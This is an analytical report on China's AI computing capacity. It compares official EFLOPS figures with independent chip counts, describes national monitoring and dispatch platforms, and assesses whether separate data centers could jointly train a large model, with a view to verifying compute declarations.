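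The NDA's early figures for the hubs are harder to reconcile with the national totals. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports that the eight hubs had 215.5 EFLOPS of computing power in the first quarter of 2025, of which 80.8%, or 174 EFLOPS, was intelligent. That is nearly twice the FP32 figure for the whole country at the end of 2024, but only 23% of the FP16 total for March 2025, although the hubs' share was about 79% by August. The NDA may have used a different conversion for the hubs, or counted only some of their data centers.

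An inspector checking regional figures against the national total would therefore have to ask how each agency measured computing power. The discrepancy in the hub figures is 574 EFLOPS if the hubs had all of the country's capacity, and more than 400 EFLOPS if they had 79% of it. Both are many times the 26 EFLOPS in the earlier example of a large training run.

### Is China's computing power "6,000 times" what the Top500 shows?

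In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared MIIT's figure of 1,882 EFLOPS with the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*, the version republished by The Star, puts the official figure at more than 6,000 times China's computing power on the list. The article quotes unnamed experts on a possible "dark pool" of Chinese computing power but warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

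Much of the difference comes from numerical precision. The Top500 ranks machines by their FP64 speed, whereas MIIT uses FP16. The Star estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. This reduction, by a factor between 8 and 16, would lower the ratio from 6,000 to between about 390 and 740.

Even this adjustment is probably too small. An H100 is about 15 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64, but for an H20 the ratio is 148, because Nvidia gave it an FP64 speed of only 1 TFLOPS. Clusters of such chips can be very useful for AI and still score poorly on the Top500's test.

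The two figures also measure different things. To enter the Top500, an operator runs a standard test across a whole machine and submits the result. Eadline (2023) explains in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* that the test can fail if a single server breaks down, and that slow connections between servers lower the score. MIIT adds up the rated speeds of chips in separate buildings, and most of those chips have never worked together on one problem. Eadline compares this to adding up the horsepower of 900,000 cars to match a Saturn V rocket.

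The Top500 list also has far fewer entries than China has data centers. The 500 machines on the June 2023 list had a combined speed of 5.24 EFLOPS. Eadline calculated that China would need about 18,000 machines of average Top500 speed to reach the 197 EFLOPS it reported that year. He concluded that the figure made more sense as a measure of computing power in AI and cloud data centers, whose owners rarely submit results to the list. Chinese institutions have also stopped entering their most advanced machines, so the list understates even the country's conventional supercomputing power.

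American computing power would also look "dark" by the same comparison. El Capitan, the government supercomputer at the top of the November 2025 TOP500 list, runs at about 1.8 EFLOPS in FP64. A private cluster of 100,000 H100s would be rated at about 99 EFLOPS in FP16, 55 times El Capitan's figure, and its owner would not have to enter it in the list.

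## Does the official total match independent counts of chips?

The official total roughly matches independent counts. The total for the end of 2025, 1,590 EFLOPS, equals the rated speed of about 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, and the most detailed independent count is about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The match could be partly accidental, because the independent count has a wide range and MIIT doesn't publish which chips its total includes. The official total also reached that level only after a jump in late 2025 that the known supply of chips doesn't easily explain.

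### ChinaTalk's count of chips

An H100-equivalent is a quantity of chips with the same rated speed as one H100. The unit lets researchers add up different chip models, though it ignores memory and software, which also affect performance. In the first part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, Aqib Zakaria used this unit to estimate all the AI computing that Chinese companies could access. For each chip model, he divided its speed at 8-bit precision by the H100's and multiplied the result by the number of chips.

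| Source of chips | Median (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, but each has only 15% of an H100's rated speed, so together they add 224,000 H100-equivalents. They also bought 116,000 H800s, which Nvidia sold for about a year before American regulators restricted them, and each of these counts as one H100-equivalent. The number of A100s imported before October 2022 is the least certain. Nvidia sold that model worldwide, and Epoch AI, the research group whose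 data Zakaria uses, can say only that China probably bought between 10% and 20% of them.

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, with 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon, Hygon and five smaller makers add about 204,000 H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how to convert Chinese chips, especially Huawei's, into H100-equivalents.

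For chips smuggled in 2024, Zakaria used a median estimate of 140,000 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100. For 2025 he ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and tallies the results. Its median was 312,000, up 30% from his earlier 240,000 because of a court case alleging that executives at the server maker Supermicro plotted to sell billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China.

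Remote access means renting chips in other countries over the internet. Zakaria added up known and reported projects, mostly in Southeast Asia, and allowed for some that nobody has found. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, but describes the low end as more likely. The official total leaves these chips out, so they don't belong in the comparison. Under an agreement, the host country would presumably have to declare them.

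Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader commented that this delay doesn't prevent training, which seems right. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside the same site, so their distance from the company's engineers matters little.

### Working back from demand

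In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI services need. Like Zakaria, he arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the two didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance would together keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. The largest category was companies that build AI models into their own software, at 50,000. Some 300 million casual users needed about 1,000. He assumed that chips used for inference are busy 55% of the time, so he divided 237,000 by 0.55 to get 431,000.

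For training, he started from the 2.788 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raised that by half because he assumed Chinese developers understate their computing. He then estimated how many runs the large and mid-sized developers carry out and added research and failed experiments, which gave 298 million chip-hours a year. A chip that trains for four months a year at 80% use supplies 2,336 hours, so the work would take about 128,000 H100-equivalents. Adding inference brings the total to about 558,000.

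The estimate depends most on the last step, where Corvino assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are running at a given moment. He divided 558,000 by 0.2 to get 2.8 million. Assuming 10% would give 5.6 million, and 30% would give 1.9 million.

This step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes idle chips, because Corvino allowed for them in both the inference and the training figures. By his numbers, about 271,000 H100-equivalents are in use at any moment, with 237,000 for inference and a yearly average of 34,000 for training. Dividing that total by 0.2 gives about 1.4 million, half his estimate.

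The match between the two articles therefore only weakly supports the supply count. Even if the arithmetic were sound, the match wouldn't confirm the figure for China itself, because the matching total of 2.8 million includes a million chips abroad. Corvino's forecasts are another reason for caution. If inference only doubled in 2026, his method would put China's stock at about 5 million chips by the end of the year. The official total for September was equivalent to 2.6 million, and adding another million or so abroad would still leave it far below his figure.

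### Converting the official total

The official total of 1,590 EFLOPS equals about 1.61 million H100-equivalents, based on the H100's FP16 speed of 989 TFLOPS. That is 11% lower than the 1.82 million total from the first three rows of ChinaTalk's table.

Zakaria doesn't seem to have used the official total. A reader pointed out the total in a comment on the article and asked whether it affected the estimate. The agreement between the two figures is therefore evidence that the official one has the right order of magnitude. If MIIT had inflated it several times over, or if most of China's AI chips were in data centers that report nothing, the figures would probably be much further apart.

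The comparison also suggests that the ministry uses the lower of Nvidia's two FP16 ratings, at least for most chips. At the higher rating, 1,590 EFLOPS would represent only about 800,000 H100s, but legal imports and Chinese-made chips alone come to 1.36 million.

An 11% difference is large for checking a declaration, though. It amounts to about 208,000 H100-equivalents, or 206 EFLOPS, enough for eight clusters of the size in the earlier example of a large training run. The difference could be much larger, because ChinaTalk's ranges for the three categories inside China add up to anywhere from 1.15 million to 3 million H100-equivalents. It is unlikely that all three estimates are wrong in the same direction, but any official total from about 1,140 to 2,980 EFLOPS would fit the count.

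### How errors could cancel out

The largest unknown is whether the official total includes smuggled chips. If it leaves them out, the comparable outside count is 1.36 million H100-equivalents, and the official total exceeds it by about 240,000. MIIT might be counting chips that ChinaTalk doesn't, such as Nvidia models older than the A100 and small cards for inference. China certainly has many of these. ChinaTalk's lists of legal and Chinese-made chips contain about 4.4 million units, sold over more than five years, while IDC reported sales of more than 2.7 million accelerators in China in 2024 alone.

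If the ministry includes every smuggled chip in a working data center, the official total is about 208,000 too low. That gap is also easy to explain, because some chips are in storage or in transit, some are in companies' own buildings, and some have broken. Zakaria did not subtract chips that had burned out. If a tenth of the stock had failed, that would account for nearly the whole difference.

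Both explanations fit, so the agreement doesn't show whether the official figures include smuggled chips. Operators have less reason to hide these chips from Chinese officials than from American ones, because selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was mostly smuggled chips, Chinese customs recorded them.

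ChinaTalk compares chips at 8-bit precision and MIIT at 16-bit, but this makes little difference because most of the important chips, including the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits. An H20 equals 0.15 of an H100 on either measure. For Huawei's Ascend 910C, ChinaTalk's conversion gives 0.77. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk put a Huawei system of 384 of these chips at about 300 PFLOPS at 16 bits, or 0.79 of an H100 per chip.

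The official total and the outside count both rely on the chips' rated speeds. Zakaria warns that Chinese chips may not perform as their makers promise. If Huawei's chips reached only three-quarters of their rated speed relative to an H100, they would be worth about 175,000 fewer H100-equivalents. Both counts would then be too high, but they would still agree.

### Half a million H100s in one quarter

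The match also depends on using the figure for the end of 2025. In September 2025 the official total was equivalent to only 1.07 million H100s. Over the next three months it grew by about 536 EFLOPS, or 540,000 H100s, which is more than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

Legal imports can't explain the increase. Nvidia had stopped selling the H20 to China in April 2025, and shipments of the more powerful H200 had not begun by January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The new chips would have to be Chinese-made or smuggled. If a quarter of all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count arrived in those three months, which is a generous assumption, they would add 226,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 during 2025, an average of 120,000 per quarter. Together, the two sources would supply about 346,000, almost 200,000 less than the increase.

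Supply could cover the whole increase only if smuggling was near the top of Epoch's range, which is 1.29 million for the year. Operators would also have had to install and report every chip almost at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a cluster can take weeks or months to start working after the chips are delivered.

Building enough data centers would also have been difficult. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate the capacity of Huawei's data center near Hohhot. As of November 2026, the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Adding 540,000 H100-equivalents in one quarter would be like opening nearly seven of these sites, whose computing equipment would use more than 1.1 gigawatts.

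The problem mostly disappears over a longer period. From March to December 2025, the official total rose by 842 EFLOPS, or about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Nine months of smuggling at Epoch's median rate would supply 360,000 of them. Chinese chipmakers would have had to supply the other 490,000, a little over half of ChinaTalk's total count, which is plausible if their output was rising. The official total barely moved in the second quarter, so it seems to have lagged behind deliveries for part of the year and then caught up.

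Operators might have finished installing chips they had bought earlier, or MIIT might have begun to receive reports from more operators. The published figures don't separate the two. The ministry seems not to have revised its older figures to match any wider coverage, because its growth rate for June 2026 still matches the total it announced a year earlier. So if more operators began reporting in late 2025, their existing chips would appear in the series as growth.

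The official total rose by another 1,002 EFLOPS between December 2025 and September 2026, equivalent to about a million H100s. Global Times reports that China had 42 large AI computing clusters at the end of 2025, and MIIT counted 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators in September 2026. If the two counts use the same definition, the ten new sites would have needed an average of about 100,000 H100-equivalents each to supply the whole increase, more than the Horinger site has. Much of the growth must have come from expansion at existing sites, smaller facilities or new reporting.

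Huawei could have supplied only part of the official total. Its production is limited by a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power.

Smuggling may have been larger than the earlier estimates. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who work with the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, write in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. An H100 needs nearly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and networking equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run about a million of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so 1.5 gigawatts of them would match the computing power of about 1.3 million H100s. Both figures are well above Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 for the end of 2025, although the 1.5 gigawatts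 may include chips that arrived in 2026.

Legal sales of the H200 could have a much larger effect. The H200 has about the same rated speed as the H100. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Adding that many chips would also have more than doubled the official total for September 2026. The total has risen in 2026 by only a third of what they would add, so that many H200s had not reached the data centers that MIIT counts.

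### Epoch's count of smuggled chips

Smuggling is the least certain part of any count of chips inside China, and Epoch AI's estimate of it is the most thorough. The estimate uses two kinds of evidence. On the export side, Epoch listed the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or were diverted to China, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then lowered the figure to account for possibly false allegations and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the trade, but considered anything from 10% to 80% possible. The median result was 530,000.

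On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers by the amount each sells, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own deliveries, which gave 700,000. Combining the two simulations produced a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch's estimate differs from ChinaTalk's 452,000 mostly because of which chip models were smuggled. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. One of these, the B200, has about as much computing power as 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk counted every chip in CNAS's 2024 estimate as an H100, although about a third were slower A100s. Replacing ChinaTalk's estimate with Epoch's median raises the total inside China from 1.82 million to 2.02 million, which puts the official figure 20% below the total instead of 11%.

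### Sales records and project documents

Other outside estimates cover less, so their totals are lower. The table converts them to H100-equivalents at FP16 where the source gives EFLOPS.

| Estimate | Date | What it covers | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official total | End of 2025 | AI computing in China's data centers | 1.61 million |
| ChinaTalk | About the end of 2025 | Legal, smuggled and Chinese-made chips in China | 1.82 million |
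| Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) | End of 2025 | Nvidia and AMD chips bought legally, and Huawei chips | About 1.1 million |
| IDC | 2024 | Intelligent computing power at FP16 | 0.73 million |
| Strider and SCSP's *China’s AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) | Early 2025 | Operating AI centers found in public documents | About 0.35 million |

Epoch's figure isn't an independent check on ChinaTalk's, because Zakaria took his numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch. If Epoch has misjudged Huawei's production, both figures are wrong by the same amount. Adding Epoch's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's figure for the smaller Chinese chipmakers gives just under 2 million.

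Epoch now uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips end up, instead of who bought them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips made there. If that share held at the end of 2025, when the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, China had about 2 million. However, Epoch published the share in October 2026, so it may reflect later data.

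IDC's estimate for 2024 is 3% below MIIT's first FP16 figure, from March 2025, so the two sources agreed closely before the late-2025 jump. IDC prepares the estimate with the server maker Inspur, which has its own sales data. But CAICT also uses IDC's data, so the official and commercial figures may not be fully independent.

Strider, a private intelligence company, and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit, searched Chinese documents for data centers instead of counting chips. They looked for facilities that Chinese sources call intelligent computing centers or supercomputing centers, or describe as serving AI work. They found 207 that companies or public bodies had announced before March 2025, including two in Southeast Asia, and put their combined capacity at more than 750 EFLOPS.

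That number is almost the same as MIIT's 748 EFLOPS for March 2025, but only by coincidence. About 395 EFLOPS of it belonged to unfinished centers. The 106 operating centers had about 350 EFLOPS, which is partly a forecast because Strider and SCSP used the full planned capacity of centers that were only partly open. They found no capacity figure for 12 of the operating sites. They also couldn't tell which centers reported in FP16 and which in FP32, so the conversion in the table assumes FP16 for all of them.

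A careful search of public documents therefore found less than half of the capacity the government reported. The rest was probably mostly in cloud companies' data centers, which the companies may not advertise as intelligent computing centers. The Federal Reserve (2026) likewise treats Epoch's separate list of Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound, because the list contains only verified systems and information about China's computing is hard to get.

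Counting only visible sites can also distort comparisons between countries. *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* found that China had 15% of the performance of the AI supercomputers in its public dataset. In Epoch's sales data, Chinese companies have just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling and the different dates explain some of the gap, but the supercomputer dataset depends on which clusters the researchers could find.

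### Chips without a named owner

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch's ownership data to examine how large a hidden cluster could be. They write that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to specific companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners.

The figure of 1.12 million should be labeled H100-equivalents, not chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s and 1.25 million Huawei Ascends, so it must have far more than 1.12 million physical chips. Epoch's counts of about 400,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, 700,000 from Huawei and 22,000 from AMD also add up to this figure. It is 5.5% of 20.2 million, in line with Epoch's "just over 5%."

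Epoch AI put all mainland Chinese customers into one category and left the breakdown by company for later work. The category covers chips sold to Chinese companies and doesn't imply that the government owns them. The chips also aren't missing, since Nvidia, Huawei and their distributors presumably know who most of the buyers were, and the buyers may have reported the chips to MIIT.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million with no known owner anywhere in the world. They treat this remainder as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very rough because it comes from subtracting one set of estimates from another. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a single error in how it had subtracted Oracle's chips that had added about a million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category.

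The limit also doesn't account for where smuggled chips appear in the data. Epoch assumes that most of them passed through server makers or small cloud companies in Asia, so the original sales would be counted under "Other" rather than China. Epoch now lists smuggled chips as a separate category, but it doesn't know how many of their owners are also official customers. At its median estimate, those chips could fill about 25 clusters of the size in the training example, and no public sales record lists the companies that have them.

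## Can the national computing network run separate centers as one?

The published evidence doesn't show that the national network can run separate centers as one, at least for training a large model. The network lets officials see roughly 60% of China's AI computing capacity, and it has begun to send customers' jobs to centers that have room. Both tasks are much easier than training one model on chips in different cities. The boldest Chinese claim about long-distance training comes from a separate research network, and the published accounts don't give the number of chips used.

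Official statements often don't distinguish between monitoring, dispatch and joint training. Monitoring means collecting data on each center's chips and how busy they are. Dispatch means sending a whole job to one center. In joint training, chips at several centers work on the same model at the same time and keep exchanging results. When MIIT announced in September 2026 that monitoring now covered the whole country, People's Posts and Telecommunications News wrote that China had entered a new stage of monitoring, coordination and dispatch across the whole network. But the same article listed putting integrated dispatch into practice as a next step.

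### Two agencies, two monitoring platforms

China has two national monitoring platforms, which are easy to confuse. The NDA's platform is at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) reported in June that this platform covered all ten hub clusters and some places outside the hubs. It had connected 1.37 million PFLOPS (1,370 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing power, about 72% of the national total.

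The connected capacity had grown only slightly by the end of the summer. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), Xinhua's August 29 report on a statement by an NDA official, gives China's total at the end of July as 2,450 EFLOPS at FP16, of which the platform monitored 1,450. That is 59%, although People's Daily and China News Service both put the share at over 60% in September. They may have divided by MIIT's total, which was probably about 2,320 EFLOPS at the end of July.

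The share fell because the national total grew much faster than the capacity connected to the platform. Between the two reports, the platform added 80 EFLOPS while the total rose by about 550. Capacity outside the platform nearly doubled, from about 530 to 1,000 EFLOPS. The latter figure is almost 40 times the 26 EFLOPS in the earlier example of a large training run.

MIIT's statement that monitoring is nationwide refers to its own China Computing Power Platform (中国算力平台). According to Xinhua, He Baohong of CAICT said this platform had connected to the platforms of all 31 provincial-level regions. A year earlier it had connected to ten. MIIT's and the NDA's statements can both be true because MIIT was counting provinces and the NDA was counting capacity, and a province can connect its platform to the national one before it has connected all its data centers. MIIT's announcement didn't give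 a share of capacity. Two weeks later, China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) still described the platform as "steadily connecting" the provincial ones.

The ministry also surveys computing resources, which doesn't require live connections. For the 2024 survey, it had operators register every site with more than 100 standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, according to a notice from Shanghai's economy and information commission. A site with 100 such racks has 250 kilowatts, enough for about 170 H100s, so the threshold is low enough to include any cluster that could train a leading model. Operators enter the information themselves, and the notice doesn't mention inspections. The register is probably one source of the official total, and it may include many sites that send no live data.

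### What the platforms receive

The NDA's platform receives data on capacity and load. Deng Qing of Pengcheng Laboratory told People's Daily that dispatch depends on real-time data about the location, workload and utilization of computing resources. Deng didn't mention data on customers or individual jobs.

At least one city collects much more. A November 2025 interface document for Xiamen's dispatch platform sets out what each computing center reports. The center lists each accelerator's ID, brand, model, rated speed and server, and identifies customers by name and official organization code. Each day it reports how much computing each customer used, split between Chinese and Nvidia chips, along with 24 hourly readings of how busy the customer's chips, memory and network connections were.

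A long training run would probably stand out in such data, because one customer's chips would stay busy day and night for weeks. The daily report has no field for the model's name or the type of work, but centers report contracts separately, and that part of the document lists codes for different applications.

The document's reporting rules can also make precise-looking figures misleading. Xiamen defines a center's overall GPU use as the share of its computing power rented out, so if a customer rents half the chips and leaves them idle, the rate is still 50%. If a chip has a range of rated speeds, the center reports the highest, and there is no field for numerical precision.

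These rules apply only to Xiamen, and they don't show whether the city passes customers' names to the national platforms. MIIT's national, regional and industry interconnection nodes could carry that information. By June 2026 officials had approved 17 regional nodes. Under the construction plan for the nodes, a computing provider registers with a regional node and gets a unique identifier, which the provider then files with the national node. The regional node collects information about the provider's resources, the platforms that sell them, dispatched jobs and running applications, and sends it to the national node.

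The plan doesn't list the exact data fields. It has local companies build the systems that serve customers, while the telecom regulator's local offices build those that manage identifiers and monitor security. The overall system is mainly for capacity offered on the market, so a company that keeps all its chips for its own use has little reason to register.

### Sending a job to one center

A user submits a request to a regional node, which searches its records of computing resources and network routes for a match. The job then runs at the chosen center. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's dispatch platform, told People's Daily that the choice should depend on how urgent the job is, which chips it needs and what the customer can pay.

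Even a large training job can be sent this way over a modest connection. The text for a large run might be 15 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A 400-gigabit-per-second link could deliver that in 20 minutes. The receiving center could then train for months without exchanging anything with another center.

The working examples are mostly local. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province operates or is building 42 computing nodes, and its network has a delay of 1 millisecond within a city and 10 milliseconds from Wuhan to the eight hubs. People's Daily describes a radiologist there who uploads CT scans and gets a preliminary assessment in under 10 seconds. By August 2025, a dispatch platform from the Shanghai company INESA had connected 15 providers with more than 18 EFLOPS in total, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. That was about 2% of national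 capacity.

National dispatch is still at the trial stage. The official name of the NDA's platform includes the words "test and verification" (第一财经, *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻*, 2026). In late August 2026, more than 20 dispatch operators joined the platform, including China Mobile's cloud company, China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud and the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (雷, *打通算力孤岛破解调度壁垒 超20家主体入驻全国一体化算力网监测调度试验验证平台*, 2026).

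Ningxia's regional platform had joined the NDA's by the start of September. It could send monitoring data in real time, but engineers were still testing the connection for dispatch, China News Service reported.

Another new member, the National Supercomputing Internet, has brought together 250,000 GPUs, according to 钛媒体. Its main site in Zhengzhou has the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators that People's Daily calls the first of its size to use only Chinese technology. The 250,000 figure presumably means that customers can find and rent that many GPUs through one service, not that all of them can work on one job.

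MIIT's platform includes a marketplace with more than 10,000 registered business users, over 200 providers and some 2,000 products. These are counts of accounts and listings. The number of jobs or card-hours sold through the marketplace would be a better measure, but the September announcements didn't give either figure.

The interconnection plan set 2026 as the date for dispatching computing work across different owners, chip designs and regions. Zhang Huawei said in June that the industry still had to settle how to schedule resources, whether it needed a single authority to do so, and how to share the benefits. Settling these questions may be as hard as the engineering, because a cloud company has little reason to send a paying customer to a competitor.

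Economic Information Daily reports that more than 70 transmission channels now link the hubs and other important regions, but it doesn't give their bandwidth. Joint training across centers depends on that bandwidth, though it hardly matters for most dispatched jobs.

### Forty seconds per exchange

In the simplest form of joint training, each center has a full copy of the model. The centers process different batches of data, and each calculates how the model's parameters should change. Before the next step, they exchange and average these changes so the copies stay identical.

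The exchange involves one number for every parameter. At two bytes per number, a model with a trillion parameters exchanges 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending this over one 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds.

A 40-second delay matters less the longer the centers calculate between exchanges. The 100-day run in the earlier example, with about 9 × 10^25 operations, could train a trillion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. If the developer divides the data into 500,000 steps of 30 million tokens, each step takes about 17 seconds. The table shows how long the run would take if two centers each had half the chips and stopped calculating during every exchange.

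| Arrangement | Time per exchange | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All chips at one center | none | 100 days |
| One link, exchange after every step | 40 seconds | 331 days |
| Ten links, exchange after every step | 4 seconds | 123 days |
| One link, exchange after every 100 steps | 40 seconds | 102 days |

If the centers exchanged data over one link after every step, the chips would be idle 70% of the time. Ten links would eliminate most of that idle time. A single pair of optical fibers can carry dozens of 400-gigabit signals at different wavelengths, so China's state-owned carriers could probably supply ten links to a priority project.

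Distance matters much less, since a signal crosses 2,000 km of fiber in about 10 milliseconds. That delay would seriously slow chips that share the work on a single layer of the model, because they exchange results many times in each step. So developers keep those chips in the same center and send only the combined changes over the long link.

Google trained the largest version of Gemini this way, keeping several data centers synchronized throughout, according to its 2023 technical report. The obstacle is therefore the cost and availability of fast links, not a physical limit. The links would have to be faster still for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, such as DeepSeek's V3, because each step needs less calculation but the set of changes is just as large.

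### Exchanging changes less often

A developer without fast links between centers can let each center train its own copy of the model for many steps before the centers combine their changes. Google DeepMind's method for this is called DiLoCo. In the example above, an exchange after every 100 steps would add only about two days to the run. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse or require more training.

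In the February 2025 newsletter *Import AI 398*, Clark describes an improved version called Streaming DiLoCo. The centers exchange one part of the model at a time, which lowers the peak demand on the link, and keep training as they do. They also send each number in 4 bits, a quarter of the size in the example. DeepMind found that the method needed about 100 times less bandwidth, with little effect on the model's quality.

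DeepMind tested this on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Its results for 100 billion parameters came from simulations. The start-up Prime Intellect used an open-source version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size in the example. These results are almost two years old, so they are a minimum for what developers can do now. But they don't show that loosely connected centers can match a single cluster when training a trillion-parameter model.

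Clark points out that much AI policy relies on monitoring large data centers, and that distributed training weakens this approach. But a developer in China may not need distributed training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site near Hohhot has about three times the computing power in the example. Joining several sites makes sense mainly when no single site has enough free chips or electricity, or when the developer wants to avoid using one conspicuous site.

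### The 98% claim

The Future Network Test Facility is a research network that connects 40 cities through 55,000 km of optical fiber. Work on it began in 2013, and it opened in December 2025. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog article by the data-center services company Introl, reports that computing centers spread over 2,000 km on this network achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data center.

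Introl took the figure from the website Interesting Engineering and attributes it to Chinese media, so it is at least third-hand. The article doesn't give the number or type of chips, or explain how the researchers measured efficiency. It also acknowledges that the claim still needs to be validated under sustained use.

The number of chips is especially important because a small test can easily reach 98% efficiency. With the same trillion-parameter model and a single 400-gigabit link, two centers with a hundredth of the chips would need about 1,730 seconds for each step instead of 17. The 40-second exchange would then take only 2% of the time, making the centers 98% as efficient as one, but the full training run would take 28 years.

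Liu Yunjie, the project's chief director, gave the South China Morning Post more specific figures, which Introl repeats. He said training a model with hundreds of billions of parameters typically takes more than 500,000 steps, each lasting about 16 seconds on the new network. Without the network, each step would take over 20 seconds longer. This compares the facility with a slower network, not with a single data center, so it doesn't support the 98% figure. It's also unclear whether anyone completed such a run, since 500,000 steps at that speed would take 93 days.

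Liu's other example was a transfer of 72 terabytes from a radio telescope in under 1.6 hours, or about 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, exchanging the changes to a 200-billion-parameter model would take 32 seconds, twice as long as the 16-second training step Liu described. Either the training test used faster links, exchanged less data or divided the work differently, or the 16 seconds was calculated rather than measured.

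The comparison for the telescope data also uses a slow baseline, which favors the new network. According to Liu, the transfer would have taken about 699 days on the regular internet, which implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections.

The facility may still be useful for joint training. It uses deterministic networking, which guarantees bandwidth and limits delay. This helps because one late message can hold up every chip in a synchronized run. But a network that reaches 40 cities doesn't necessarily connect the AI clusters in those cities. Introl calls the facility the centerpiece of East Data West Computing, which is doubtful because work on the facility began years before that project.

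### Centers with different chips

Joint training is harder when centers have different chips, even with enough bandwidth. If one center had H100s and another had the same number of Huawei's slower Ascend 910Cs, and both processed equal amounts of data, the H100s would be idle about 23% of the time. The developer could avoid most of that idle time by giving the H100s a larger share of the data.

Software is the bigger problem. Nvidia and Huawei have different programming tools and systems for moving data between chips, so engineers would have to build and test a connection between the two. The chips may also round numbers differently, which can cause errors that are hard to trace during a long computation.

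DiLoCo could make this easier because each center can use its own software between exchanges. But in a passage Clark quotes, the DeepMind researchers present training across different kinds of devices around the world as a goal for later work.

Chinese standards so far deal mainly with simpler forms of cooperation. A national committee on data standards has issued nine technical documents to help a dispatch system identify and manage different machines. In July 2026 People's Daily reported on a government research project that had produced seven international standards and a general framework for coordinating computing from different manufacturers. The article lists applications including connected vehicles, networked cameras and forest-fire prevention, but not model training. In September, China Mobile's general manager said the company's research priorities included connecting different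 chips and dispatch across regions, according to China Daily.

The rule that government-supported centers must use Chinese chips would exclude Nvidia, but Huawei, Cambricon, Enflame and other Chinese makers also have their own software. The small idle centers would be especially hard to combine. Matching the 26 EFLOPS in the example would take 65 centers the size of Wuhan's, but only four clusters of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs. The Huawei clusters would be much easier to connect, but centers with Ascend chips are already running close to full load, according to 郭.

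## Could state computing capacity host an undeclared training run?

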